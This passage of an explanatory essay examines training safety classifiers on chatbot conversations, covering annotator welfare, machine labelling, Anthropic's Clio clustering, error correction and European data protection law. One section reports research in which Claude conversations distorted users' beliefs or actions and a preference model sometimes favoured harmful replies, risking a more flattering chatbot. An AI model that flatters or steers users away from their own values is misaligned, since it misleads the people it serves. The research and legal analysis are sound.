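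The right to decline a task is also weaker if refusing means losing pay or a job. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) shows how many jobs can depend on one client. Sama issued redundancy notices after trying and failing to keep the work. Workers in that position may not risk turning down disturbing tasks. Paying them the same for a day of ordinary labelling would make it easier to refuse.

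Developers can change how images are displayed to reduce their emotional impact on reviewers. Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested this with working reviewers at Google in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019). Showing images in greyscale improved how reviewers felt, but blurring them completely made the job difficult. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, let people reveal only the parts of a blurred image they needed, which reduced exposure without making them slower or less accurate.

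The same approach doesn't quite work for text, since an annotator has to read words to understand them. A tool could show a short machine-written summary first and reveal the original only if the annotator needs it. This would also protect Nora, because the summary could describe a family member's addiction without mentioning treatment or the move back home. But the summary might leave out the phrase that shows whether she is in danger, so developers would need to compare labels made with and without the original.

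Higher pay makes it easier for workers to refuse a task, take time off or leave, though it doesn't make the material less distressing. It is also the simplest remedy for a provider to verify.

### Labelling by machine

Developers can avoid most human reading by having a model apply the labels, as GLiGuard did with GPT-4.1. A person then needs to read only a random sample and the cases where the model is uncertain. Human labels aren't a perfect standard for judging the model's labels, since even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with each other.

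The main danger of labeling with a model is that it repeats the same mistake throughout the data. A tired annotator may mislabel a few dozen messages, while a model that does not recognize a regional expression for suicide could mislabel every message that contains it. A classifier trained on those labels would learn the mistake, and a second model with similar training might not catch it.

Like users, models can also favour harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead users to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that didn't reflect their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate test on invented prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes favoured the more harmful ones. If OpenAI replaced Project Lily's reviewers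 with users' ratings, or with a model trained on such ratings, ChatGPT might become more flattering. That is a good reason to keep some trained human reviewers, but it doesn't justify showing them users' memories.

### How Clio groups conversations

Staff can sometimes learn what they need without reading conversations at all. Anthropic's tool Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, summarises large numbers of Claude conversations in several steps:

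1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic and the language.
2. Software converts the notes into lists of numbers and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
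5. A model arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can browse.

Nora's message might end up in a group called "people seeking support after a relapse into self-harm during family conflict". Staff would learn that many users were in this position and could ask specialists to write training examples about it, without reading what Nora wrote about Daniel. This partly solves the problem of finding new harms. But Clio discards small groups to protect the people in them, so it may miss a harm that only a few users have described. It also lacks the mathematical guarantee that differential privacy provides.

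Sharma and colleagues used Clio on 1.5 million consumer conversations from Claude.ai to look for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They also rated circumstances that could increase the risk, such as a user's vulnerability. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in total. About one in 300, or roughly 5,000, showed signs of severe vulnerability.

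The group descriptions can be specific. One describes users who asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, across 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent its messages with few changes. Another describes users who regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me". The published descriptions include some phrases users typed, though these are too common to identify anyone.

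The privacy rules also limited what the researchers could study. They analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow someone across several weeks. If Claude slowly made Nora more dependent through short conversations every evening, each one might look harmless.

### Errors when nobody checks

The false alarms that complicate searches for rare conversations can also distort totals like these. Suppose that the model behind the figure of 5,000 vulnerable users' conversations wrongly marks one ordinary conversation in 500. That would produce about 3,000 false alarms among 1.5 million, leaving only 2,000 correct results. If the model also misses a fifth of the genuine cases, a standard correction gives

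true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (share caught − false alarm rate)

With an observed rate of 0.333%, a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the estimated true rate is (0.333% − 0.2%) / (80% − 0.2%) ≈ 0.17%. The true number would be about 2,500 conversations, half the reported number. These error rates are invented, but the example shows why a provider has to measure its own before relying on the total.

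Measuring false alarms takes relatively little reading. Annotators could check a random 100 of the 5,000 marked conversations and estimate the share that were correct to within about ten percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to measure because, in this example, there would be only about 500 genuine cases among nearly 1.5 million unmarked conversations. An annotator would have to read roughly 3,000 of those conversations to find one.

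A model can also give a false picture of change over time. In conversations users rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people were giving feedback.

*Who's in Charge?* states that nobody viewed users' data without permission. A provider can follow that rule and still check its model by asking some users whether staff may read their conversations. But users who agree may write differently from those who refuse, so the model could make mistakes on the second group's conversations that nobody would notice.

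## European data protection law on training with conversations

In Europe, a provider needs a legal ground for each thing it does with Nora's message, including masking it, showing it to an annotator and training on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies across the EU and a few neighbouring countries, lists six grounds. The UK kept a close copy of the law after leaving the EU. Companies that train on conversations mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows a use without consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary for that interest and the person's rights don't outweigh the interest.

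### Why providers avoid consent

Consent under the GDPR has to be free, specific, informed and given through a clear action. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A training setting that is on by default would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

A provider could ask users for legally valid consent, but fewer people would agree. They could also withdraw it at any time, which is hard to act on once a model has trained on their words. Nora's consent wouldn't cover what she wrote about Daniel. Another legal ground allows uses of personal data that are necessary for a contract with the user, but a chatbot can answer Nora without the company training on her message afterwards.

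Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* concludes that legitimate interest is the only legal ground that could apply to training language models, though the group doubts that indiscriminate collection from the web would qualify. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers already often rely on this ground, though lawyers have disputed whether they may.

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators. The Irish regulator requested the opinion, which guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. The Board ranks legitimate interest equally with consent as a legal basis. A provider that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test, ideally in writing before it starts, and its users gain a right to object.

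### The three-step test

The provider must first identify an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. France's regulator, the CNIL, gave a similar list in its June 2025 guidance. Developing a safety classifier and developing a general chatbot can both meet this requirement. "Detecting requests for help with chemical weapons" is precise enough, while "advancing AI safety research" probably isn't.

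Next, the provider must show that it needs personal data. According to the EDPB, the use must achieve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. It isn't clear how well the alternative has to work. The EDPB refers to alternatives that work "just as effectively", but it also quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought in 2008 that an adequate one was enough. Another adviser wrote that a use isn't necessary if it is merely helpful to the company.

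For weapons classifiers, Anthropic's success with invented examples makes it hard to argue that training on users' conversations is necessary. The argument is stronger for a crisis classifier. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, the classifier barely detected self-harm until the team added production samples, so the invented examples weren't a real alternative by either standard. But the GDPR requires the provider to demonstrate that it complies, so a provider that wants to rely on this result should first repeat the test with examples from a current model.

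The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view of data collected from the web. In December 2024 it said that developers should explain why other sources of data wouldn't be suitable. The same reasoning would apply to chat logs.

A general chatbot is harder to assess because its purpose is broad. The provider can argue that no invented dataset shows what hundreds of millions of people ask. That justifies using some conversations, but not necessarily all conversations from users who did not opt out. The European Data Protection Board tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data.

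Finally, the provider has to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. The Board's factors include how private the information is, how many people it concerns, whether they are vulnerable and what could happen to them as a result. Benefits to those people count too. The Board notes that a model identifying harmful content can support people's mental integrity, a fundamental right in the EU. Nora might benefit from a better crisis classifier if she has another bad night.

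Users' reasonable expectations also matter a great deal. The Board says that mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean users can reasonably expect it. Many regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know that companies could train on their chats. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights when the processing was on a huge scale and users couldn't reasonably expect it. That doubt is a serious difficulty for general chatbot training.

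A provider can improve its chances by reducing the harm. The Board suggests several measures:

- masking personal details or replacing them with fake ones;
- preventing anyone from combining one person's data by means of an identifier;
- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting the data and using them, so that people can exercise their rights;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts;
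- deleting data on request even where the GDPR doesn't require it.

These measures count in the provider's favour only if they go beyond what the law requires. The waiting period would be especially useful for crisis conversations, since few people will look for a privacy setting when they are asking for help.

Applied to three systems, the test would probably come out as follows:

| | Weapons classifier | Crisis classifier | General chatbot |
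|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Clear | Clear | Acceptable, if described precisely |
| Necessity | Weak, because invented examples work | Plausible, but untested with current models | Stronger for a sample than for every chat |
| Balance | Great public benefit, but most flagged users are innocent | Benefits people like the user, but the text is very private | Little benefit to each person, and many don't expect it |
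| Likely result | Use logs for testing rather than training | Defensible with masking, a delay and an opt-out | Defensible only with a genuine opt-out |

A provider that passes all three steps still needs a separate exception to use health data, which makes it harder to train a crisis classifier.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes the balancing step for a short list of purposes, including preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. A provider could argue that weapons and crisis classifiers serve those purposes. The use of the data must still be necessary, however, and it's doubtful that a rule about protecting a vulnerable person covers training a model on her words to protect somebody else.

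### Safety exceptions and the right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to any use of their data based on legitimate interest, for reasons relating to their particular situation. The provider must then stop, unless it needs the data for a legal claim or demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The person can also demand that the provider suspend the use while it considers the objection.

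An opt-out switch gives users more than Article 21 does, because they don't have to give reasons. Anthropic could therefore defend its exception for flagged conversations by arguing that the switch is a voluntary extra that doesn't have to cover everything, and that anyone can still object under Article 21. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if users know they have this second right, and most people who have switched training off will think they have already objected. The GDPR requires providers to tell users about the right to object explicitly and separately from other information.

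Suppose Nora tells the provider that she was in crisis, that her message describes her brother's medical treatment, and that she doesn't want any model trained on it. Those reasons clearly relate to her situation, so the provider would have to stop using the message or explain its compelling reason for keeping it.

The provider would have a strong argument for training on a conversation about building a weapon, because preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as an interest can be. If people who misuse the chatbot could withdraw their conversations, they would also decide what the classifier learns about them. Banks face the same problem with fraud, and few people would think a fraudster should be able to stop a bank from learning how the fraud worked.

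The case against a broad exception is stronger. Article 21 requires a decision about one person's situation, but with a clause covering all flagged conversations, the provider would decide in advance for everyone, including many people who may have done nothing wrong. The provider also has to show a compelling need for the particular message, but removing one message from tens of thousands of training examples would hardly change the classifier.

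The losses add up if many people object, but a provider can measure the effect and present the evidence if it ever becomes serious. It can also keep scanning the conversations of people who object to training, because scanning is a separate use with its own justification. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept an exception for confirmed, serious misuse but not for everything a classifier flags. Nora's message should fall outside that exception.

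No regulator or court appears to have ruled on an exception like this. The closest judgment came from the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, which in May 2025 refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In a quick, provisional procedure, the court accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, partly because users could object beforehand. That reasoning gives little support for training on conversations after a user has refused, and private conversations deserve more protection than public posts.

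An objection also has to come before training to be fully effective. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once a model has trained on the data, since there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. This is less true of a classifier, which the provider can retrain without Nora's message. For large models, the CNIL accepts that retraining may be disproportionate and that a provider may sometimes filter the model's output instead. A filter could stop a chatbot from repeating Nora's words, but it would not remove their influence on the model.

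### Reusing a message for a new purpose

A company that collects data for one purpose can use it for another only if the two purposes are compatible, it has consent, or a specific law allows the reuse. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist.

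Nora wrote to get a reply. If the provider had told her beforehand that it would also train on her messages, it can say that training was one of the original purposes, though it would still have to pass the three-step test. If it decided to train on them only later, it would have to justify the change of purpose. This may be why Anthropic applied its 2025 terms only to new or resumed chats. But resuming a chat can bring in text that the user wrote under the old terms, and a short follow-up question is a weak reason to treat a year-old confession as newly collected.

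Training a crisis classifier on Nora's message is fairly close to her reason for writing it. Using the same message to decide which accounts to close is further from that reason and could harm users directly. The ICO treats developing a generative model and developing an application based on it as separate purposes, so a provider shouldn't expect one general statement to cover both. The EDPB expects a provider to describe the type of model, what it should do and, if known, whether it is for internal use or sale.

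The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was originally collected for, as long as the researchers protect people's rights. Anthropic's exception for "AI safety research" might benefit from this rule, since private companies can do scientific research too. But a study with a research question, a method and ethical review is much easier to defend on this basis than routine work on a commercial classifier.

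### What providers must tell people

When a provider collects a message from a user, it must tell them why it will use the message, on what legal ground, how long it will keep it and who will receive it. If the provider relies on legitimate interest, it must also name that interest. The European Data Protection Board wants this information to be accessible and easy to understand because AI training is complicated.

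The provider must also inform Daniel, even though it got his data from his sister, unless doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. This exception probably applies here, since the provider would have to identify Daniel to contact him, and might put Nora in danger by doing so. The Board says companies may use the exception only when they fully meet its conditions. They must also protect the person in other ways, for example by publishing the information.

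In September 2025 the Court of Justice clarified both this duty and the meaning of personal data in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors for comments about compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list linking codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed, and the SRB challenged the decision in court.

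The Court made three points that matter for chatbot logs. First, a personal opinion is information about the person who expresses it. Second, coded data remain personal for an organisation that can reconnect them to people, but may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to do so. Third, the duty to tell people about recipients applies when the organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether that organisation, rather than the recipient, can reconnect the data to people.

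Nora's masked message remains personal data for the provider as long as the provider can trace it to her account or find it by searching the originals. An outside company that receives only the masked text might be able to treat it as anonymous. That is much harder to justify if the text describes the only midwife on a small island, because a recipient could identify her without a key. The annotator's label may also be personal data. The Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are information about the candidate, and the label "shows signs of self-harm" is surely information about Nora.

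Constantin applies the judgment to Project Lily. On this analysis, OpenAI had to tell users, when it collected their conversations, who would receive them, whether or not a contractor in North America could work out who wrote a prompt. OpenAI can answer that its privacy policy mentions service providers who annotate data, and that the GDPR lets companies name categories of recipient instead of each firm. The dispute would then be about whether the policy is clear enough, since a line about service providers doesn't obviously tell an ordinary user that hundreds of people may read and rate chats.

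### When a trained model is anonymous

If a model contains personal data, the provider needs a legal ground to run it as well as to train it. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) was more cautious later that year and told regulators to examine each model separately.

A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model, and that somebody could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

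This test is demanding because it depends on the risk to the most exposed person, not the average person. A chatbot would fail if it repeated one user's address, even rarely. A safety classifier can pass more easily because it returns only a score. But the Board also lists membership inference among the attacks that a provider should test against. The attack by Hughes and colleagues partly succeeded, so a regulator could reasonably hesitate to call that risk insignificant, even though the attacker needed to have the conversation already.

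The Board accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. A classifier that runs on the provider's own servers and shows users only a banner is therefore much more likely to qualify as anonymous than one anybody can download. The provider must also keep records of the classifier's design, tests and test results. If it can't show that its protections work, a regulator can find a breach for that reason alone.

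The answer has practical consequences when the training was unlawful:

- If the model still contains personal data, the breach may make it unlawful for the provider to keep using the model. Regulators decide this case by case.
- If another company deploys the model, it should first have made an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully.
- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect later use.

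The last rule is logical but creates an awkward incentive, because a provider could ignore users' objections, train an anonymous classifier on their messages and keep the classifier. A regulator could still fine the provider for the training, and the Board has said that regulators can also order a model deleted. They might not do so for a safety classifier that protects people.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

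Regulators have rarely tested these rules against a chatbot provider, and the best-known attempt failed. Italy's regulator, the Garante, briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, then investigated it for more than a year and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. Its central finding was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). According to Constantin, this accounted for €9 million of the fine.

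According to the Rome court's judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report a data breach of 20 March 2023, having an inadequate privacy policy, having no system for checking users' ages, and not carrying out a publicity campaign that the regulator had ordered earlier. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian television, radio and other media to explain AI training to the public.

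In a statement quoted by ThePrint, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. That implies revenue of a little over €750,000. The company challenged the decision, and the Rome court suspended it on 21 March 2025.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both the fine and the order for a media campaign, as WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) reports. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the next day, presented the ruling as a defeat for the substance of the regulator's case. But after the court released its full reasoning, PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* reported that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, with consequences for how regulators handle cross-border cases.

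OpenAI won, but the court did not approve its training or decide whether legitimate interest covers training on ChatGPT conversations.

Providers have had very few binding decisions to guide or restrain them. Cross-Border Data Forum sums up European enforcement against generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which is a slight understatement because the Garante also fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025.

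### The Irish regulator's statement

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) matters more than most regulators because it is the lead authority for the many large technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. On 4 December 2026 it published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, which concerns AI agents that users connect to their email or direct messages.

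Several companies had planned to train models on data that such tools extracted from private messages. They committed not to do so after the Commission told them that this would seriously intrude on both users and non-users and would not comply with the GDPR. The Commission says it will make sure they keep this commitment and will take further action if necessary. Several companies also promised the Commission that they would not train on special category data, though discussions on that are continuing.

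This public statement is the firmest position that a European regulator has taken on private text, and it had immediate results, but it is not a formal decision. The Commission doesn't name the companies or explain which part of the GDPR the plans would have breached. That leaves little for a company that disagrees to contest, and other providers get little guidance for their own plans.

The statement doesn't make training on ordinary chatbot conversations unlawful. In the same document, the Data Protection Commission reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, which suggests it doesn't consider all such training illegal. A message to a chatbot also differs from a message to a friend, because the company itself answers it.

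The difference is smaller for people like Daniel. The Commission worries about people who write to someone without knowing that the recipient's AI agent can read their messages. Daniel, similarly, doesn't know that Nora described him to a chatbot. If she pasted one of his emails into the chat, the provider would hold the kind of text it has promised not to take from her inbox. It would be sensible to exclude pasted messages from training too, where software can recognise them.

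The Commission mentions no exception for safety, so its position, taken literally, would bar a company from training even a misuse classifier on emails that an agent had opened.

### The EU's proposed changes

The law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Several of its data protection proposals would affect training on conversations. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that coded data was no longer personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Another proposal, a new Article 88c, would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems, under certain conditions. The Commission also proposed a new exception to the ban on using special category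 data, a ban that ztfr.eu considers a direct obstacle to AI training.

The EU's member states, negotiating through the Council, rejected the narrower definition of personal data, which the EDPB and the EDPS had also criticised. The Council's version keeps the current definition and has the EDPB write guidelines on when data count as anonymous, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Nora's masked message would therefore remain personal data for the provider.

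Member states opposed Article 88c in April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council then planned to delete the article and keep only a weaker explanatory passage, a plan the law firm Noerr criticised in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*. But the position the Council agreed on 21 October includes the article again, now numbered 88bis.

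Sources disagree about what the article would change. Max Schrems's campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including the use of chats that people wrote years ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to comply, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. KIberblick describes a more modest rule that lets companies use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest as the GDPR already defines it. On that reading, companies would still have to show that the use is necessary and weigh people's rights.

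The modest reading would change little for Nora. It would mainly confirm that building an AI system can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB already accepts. If noyb is right, the provider would no longer have to pass the balancing test before training on her message. Her right to object would then become her main protection, and safety exceptions would matter far more than they do now.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Both could be true, since the German objections Rudl describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

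None of this is law yet. In June two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards on people's rights proposed in an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then have to negotiate a final text with the Council. Until that text takes effect, a provider that trains on European users' conversations has to pass the existing test.

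## Conversations about health, sexuality, crime and children

Nora's message describes self-harm and treatment for alcoholism, so a legitimate interest alone doesn't make training on it lawful. Article 9 of the GDPR bans using health data and other special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't among them.

Safety classifiers keep running into this ban and related rules because of what they are meant to find:

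| What the classifier looks for | What a message may reveal | Additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders | The user's health | Article 9 |
| Sexual content | Sex life or sexual orientation | Article 9 |
| Extremism and hate | Political or religious beliefs | Article 9 |
| Weapons, fraud, hacking | A possible offence | Article 10 |
| Sexual abuse of children | A child's sex life and a possible offence | Articles 9 and 10, and criminal law |

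### How far Article 9 reaches

Article 9 also covers ethnic origin, trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. It can apply even when a person doesn't state such facts outright. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the names of Lithuanian officials' partners, published online under an anti-corruption law, were special category data because readers could infer the officials' sexual orientation from them. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even when the medicine might have been for somebody else.

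Many ordinary chats could qualify on this reading. A user who asks for a recipe suitable for Ramadan has probably revealed a religion. The UK regulator takes a narrower view that depends on how certain the inference is and whether the company draws it deliberately. Even this view covers a crisis classifier, because its purpose is to infer something about a person's health. If it scores a novelist's draft as probable self-harm, the provider may have created health data about the novelist, even though the inference is wrong.

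A provider can't avoid the ban by arguing that it never asked for sensitive information. Snap tried this argument in a case about My AI, the chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat. Snap used what people typed to choose advertisements, and said users had forced any sensitive details on it against its advice. The Cologne Regional Court rejected this argument on 17 September 2026, according to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026). The court found no support for the idea that the ban depends on a company's intentions.

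The judges noted that My AI invited people to ask it all sorts of questions, while the advice not to share sensitive information was on a separate page that most users would never see. Before first use, people had to press "Okay" on a notice that their information could be used to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements (Pfitzer, 2026, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*). The court held that this click wasn't consent. Snap could have to pay up to €250,000 for each breach of the order (Rijo, 2026, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*).

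The case concerned advertising, and a court might be more willing to allow safety training. In the 2025 case about Meta's training on public posts, the higher court in the same city was more lenient. It reasoned that because Meta wasn't looking for sensitive facts about third parties, the ban would apply to those facts only once someone asked for their removal. That argument might help the developer of a general chatbot, but not a developer who searches for messages about suicide.

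### The Belgian decision

Belgium's data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données) applied Article 9 directly to training on chats in a decision published on 17 November 2026. Complainants alleged that the company behind an app for creating personalised chatbots had used people's conversations to train and run its chatbots without a valid legal ground. The authority's summary, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, divides the conversations into ordinary and sensitive data. Sensitive data includes anything from which someone could infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religion.

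The authority sided with the company on ordinary conversations. It accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in making its chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, and that it needed the data to do so. It also found that the company had several safeguards in place and that users could reasonably expect this training. That last finding is generous, given how many regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know about such training.

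The company needed users' explicit consent to use sensitive conversations and didn't have it. The authority also found that the company hadn't explained clearly enough how it used either sensitive or ordinary data, although it corrected its privacy policy on ordinary data during the proceedings.

The authority issued a reprimand rather than a fine because the company had already made some improvements. It gave the company four months to correct how it trains on sensitive data and what it tells users about that training. After that, the company would owe €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches, or €730,000 if both continued for a year. That sum might stop a small app but would be a minor expense for a large provider. The parties have 30 days to appeal. If both periods run from publication, the appeal period ends around 17 December 2026 and the daily penalties could start in mid-March 2027.

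The authority didn't name the company. SAICC published a similar complaint by two people against Chai, another app for creating chatbots, but the authority hasn't confirmed a connection.

The decision binds only this company and concerns training to improve replies, not to detect harm. But the authority's reasoning about consent doesn't depend on the commercial purpose, so a provider that trained a crisis classifier on Nora's message would also need explicit consent unless another exception applied. Ireland's regulator likewise told large technology companies in December that they may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

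### Separating sensitive chats from ordinary ones

The Belgian solution requires the company to know which chats are sensitive, so it has to examine them, at least by machine. But examining a chat about depression already uses health data, and the authority's summary doesn't explain how to solve this problem.

In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The Cologne court took the same approach to My AI. Applied strictly to chatbots, this would rule out training on almost any large collection of conversations without explicit consent.

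A provider could ask everyone for explicit consent and train only on the chats of people who agree. It wouldn't need to sort the chats, but it would probably lose most of its data. Or it could separate chats by where people write them. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, is a separate space for health questions, and OpenAI doesn't train its main models on conversations there. This works for someone who sets out to discuss a blood test, but Nora, who began by asking about sleep, would probably have stayed in the ordinary chat.

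The provider could also sort chats automatically as they arrive. It must process Nora's message anyway to answer her, and the same system could mark the conversation as unavailable for training. The sorting would then serve only to protect her. A Court of Justice ruling from December 2025 gives this idea some support. The Court required the operator of an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, which it could hardly do without examining them. If a company can screen advertisements to comply with Article 9, it should arguably be able to screen chats for the same reason.

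Sorting would still leave mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 out of a million chats are sensitive, and that a cautious filter catches 95% of them while also removing 10% of the ordinary ones. The training set would keep 810,000 ordinary chats and 5,000 sensitive ones, so the sensitive share would be

5,000 / 815,000 ≈ 0.6%

That is a large improvement on 10%, and a regulator would probably treat it as a serious effort to comply. But on the strictest reading of the Meta ruling, the 5,000 could still make the whole set unlawful.

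### Exceptions that might cover safety training

A developer of a crisis classifier needs the very chats that this filter removes, so it has to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 9. Six of the ten are worth considering for Nora's message:

| Exception | Would it cover training on her message? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes, for facts about Nora |
| Protecting someone's life when they can't consent | No, because training happens after the emergency |
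| Data the person has clearly made public | No, because she wrote in a private chat |
| Health care under professional secrecy | Probably not, because the provider isn't treating her |
| Substantial public interest | Only if EU or national law provides for it |
| Scientific research | Possibly, if EU or national law provides for it |

Explicit consent means that Nora must expressly agree to this particular use, so a training setting that is on by default isn't enough. Her agreement to a request made some days after the conversation could qualify, if the request named the health information and the classifier.

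Nora's consent still wouldn't cover the information about Daniel's treatment for alcoholism, and the Belgian authority's summary discusses only users' consent. On a strict reading, a provider can't train on her message until it has removed or rewritten the facts about Daniel, even if she wants it to.

The research exception looks more promising, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. German law allows researchers to use special category data without consent if the research needs it and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people the data is about. A published study of how people hint at suicide could meet that test, but retraining a commercial classifier every few months probably couldn't, even if the company called it safety research.

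UK law is unusually helpful to developers who rely on public interest. One of its conditions covers protecting children and adults at risk, and explicitly includes protecting a type of individual as well as a particular one. A provider could therefore argue that a crisis classifier protects people like Nora. But the condition applies only where the provider can't obtain consent, can't reasonably be expected to, or would undermine the protection by asking. A chatbot company would struggle to show any of these, because it can ask Nora for consent on her screen.

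The EU's AI Act also allows some developers to use special category data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. This might justify checking whether a classifier misses suicidal messages from a particular ethnic group, but it wouldn't justify collecting the messages to build the classifier.

The EU or a member state could pass a law that specifically allows developers to train crisis classifiers on real messages, with limits on who can read the messages and how long they are kept. That would be more honest than stretching the existing exceptions, and legislators could demand evidence that invented examples don't work. Without such a law, explicit consent is the safest choice in the EU.

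### The proposed exception for AI

The Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and running AI systems. Under the European Commission's text, developers would still have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data, and they would have to remove any they found in their training data or model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would instead have to make sure that the model didn't reveal the data and that nobody else received it.

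This would solve the problem of the 5,000 missed chats, because a provider that had filtered its data carefully could use the rest without fearing that one missed confession made all of it unlawful.

The proposal would barely help developers train a crisis classifier. A developer who searches for messages about self-harm isn't trying to avoid health data, and would have to delete Nora's message on finding it. The proposal would therefore make it easier to train a general chatbot on conversations, but training that might help people in crisis would remain as difficult as before.

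White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's October position on the package added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Clearer standards might make it safer to send masked chats to an outside annotator, but they wouldn't create an exception for the health data in those chats.

### Requests for help with crime

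Article 10 allows a company to use personal data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises the use and provides safeguards. Consent alone doesn't lift this restriction.

It's unclear whether the restriction covers a flagged request for criminal help. The Court of Justice has held that it extends to information about investigations and trials, even if the offence is never proven. UK law expressly includes alleged offences. But someone who asks a chatbot how to pick a lock may own the lock, and asking usually isn't an offence. A classifier's score also isn't an allegation of a specific crime.

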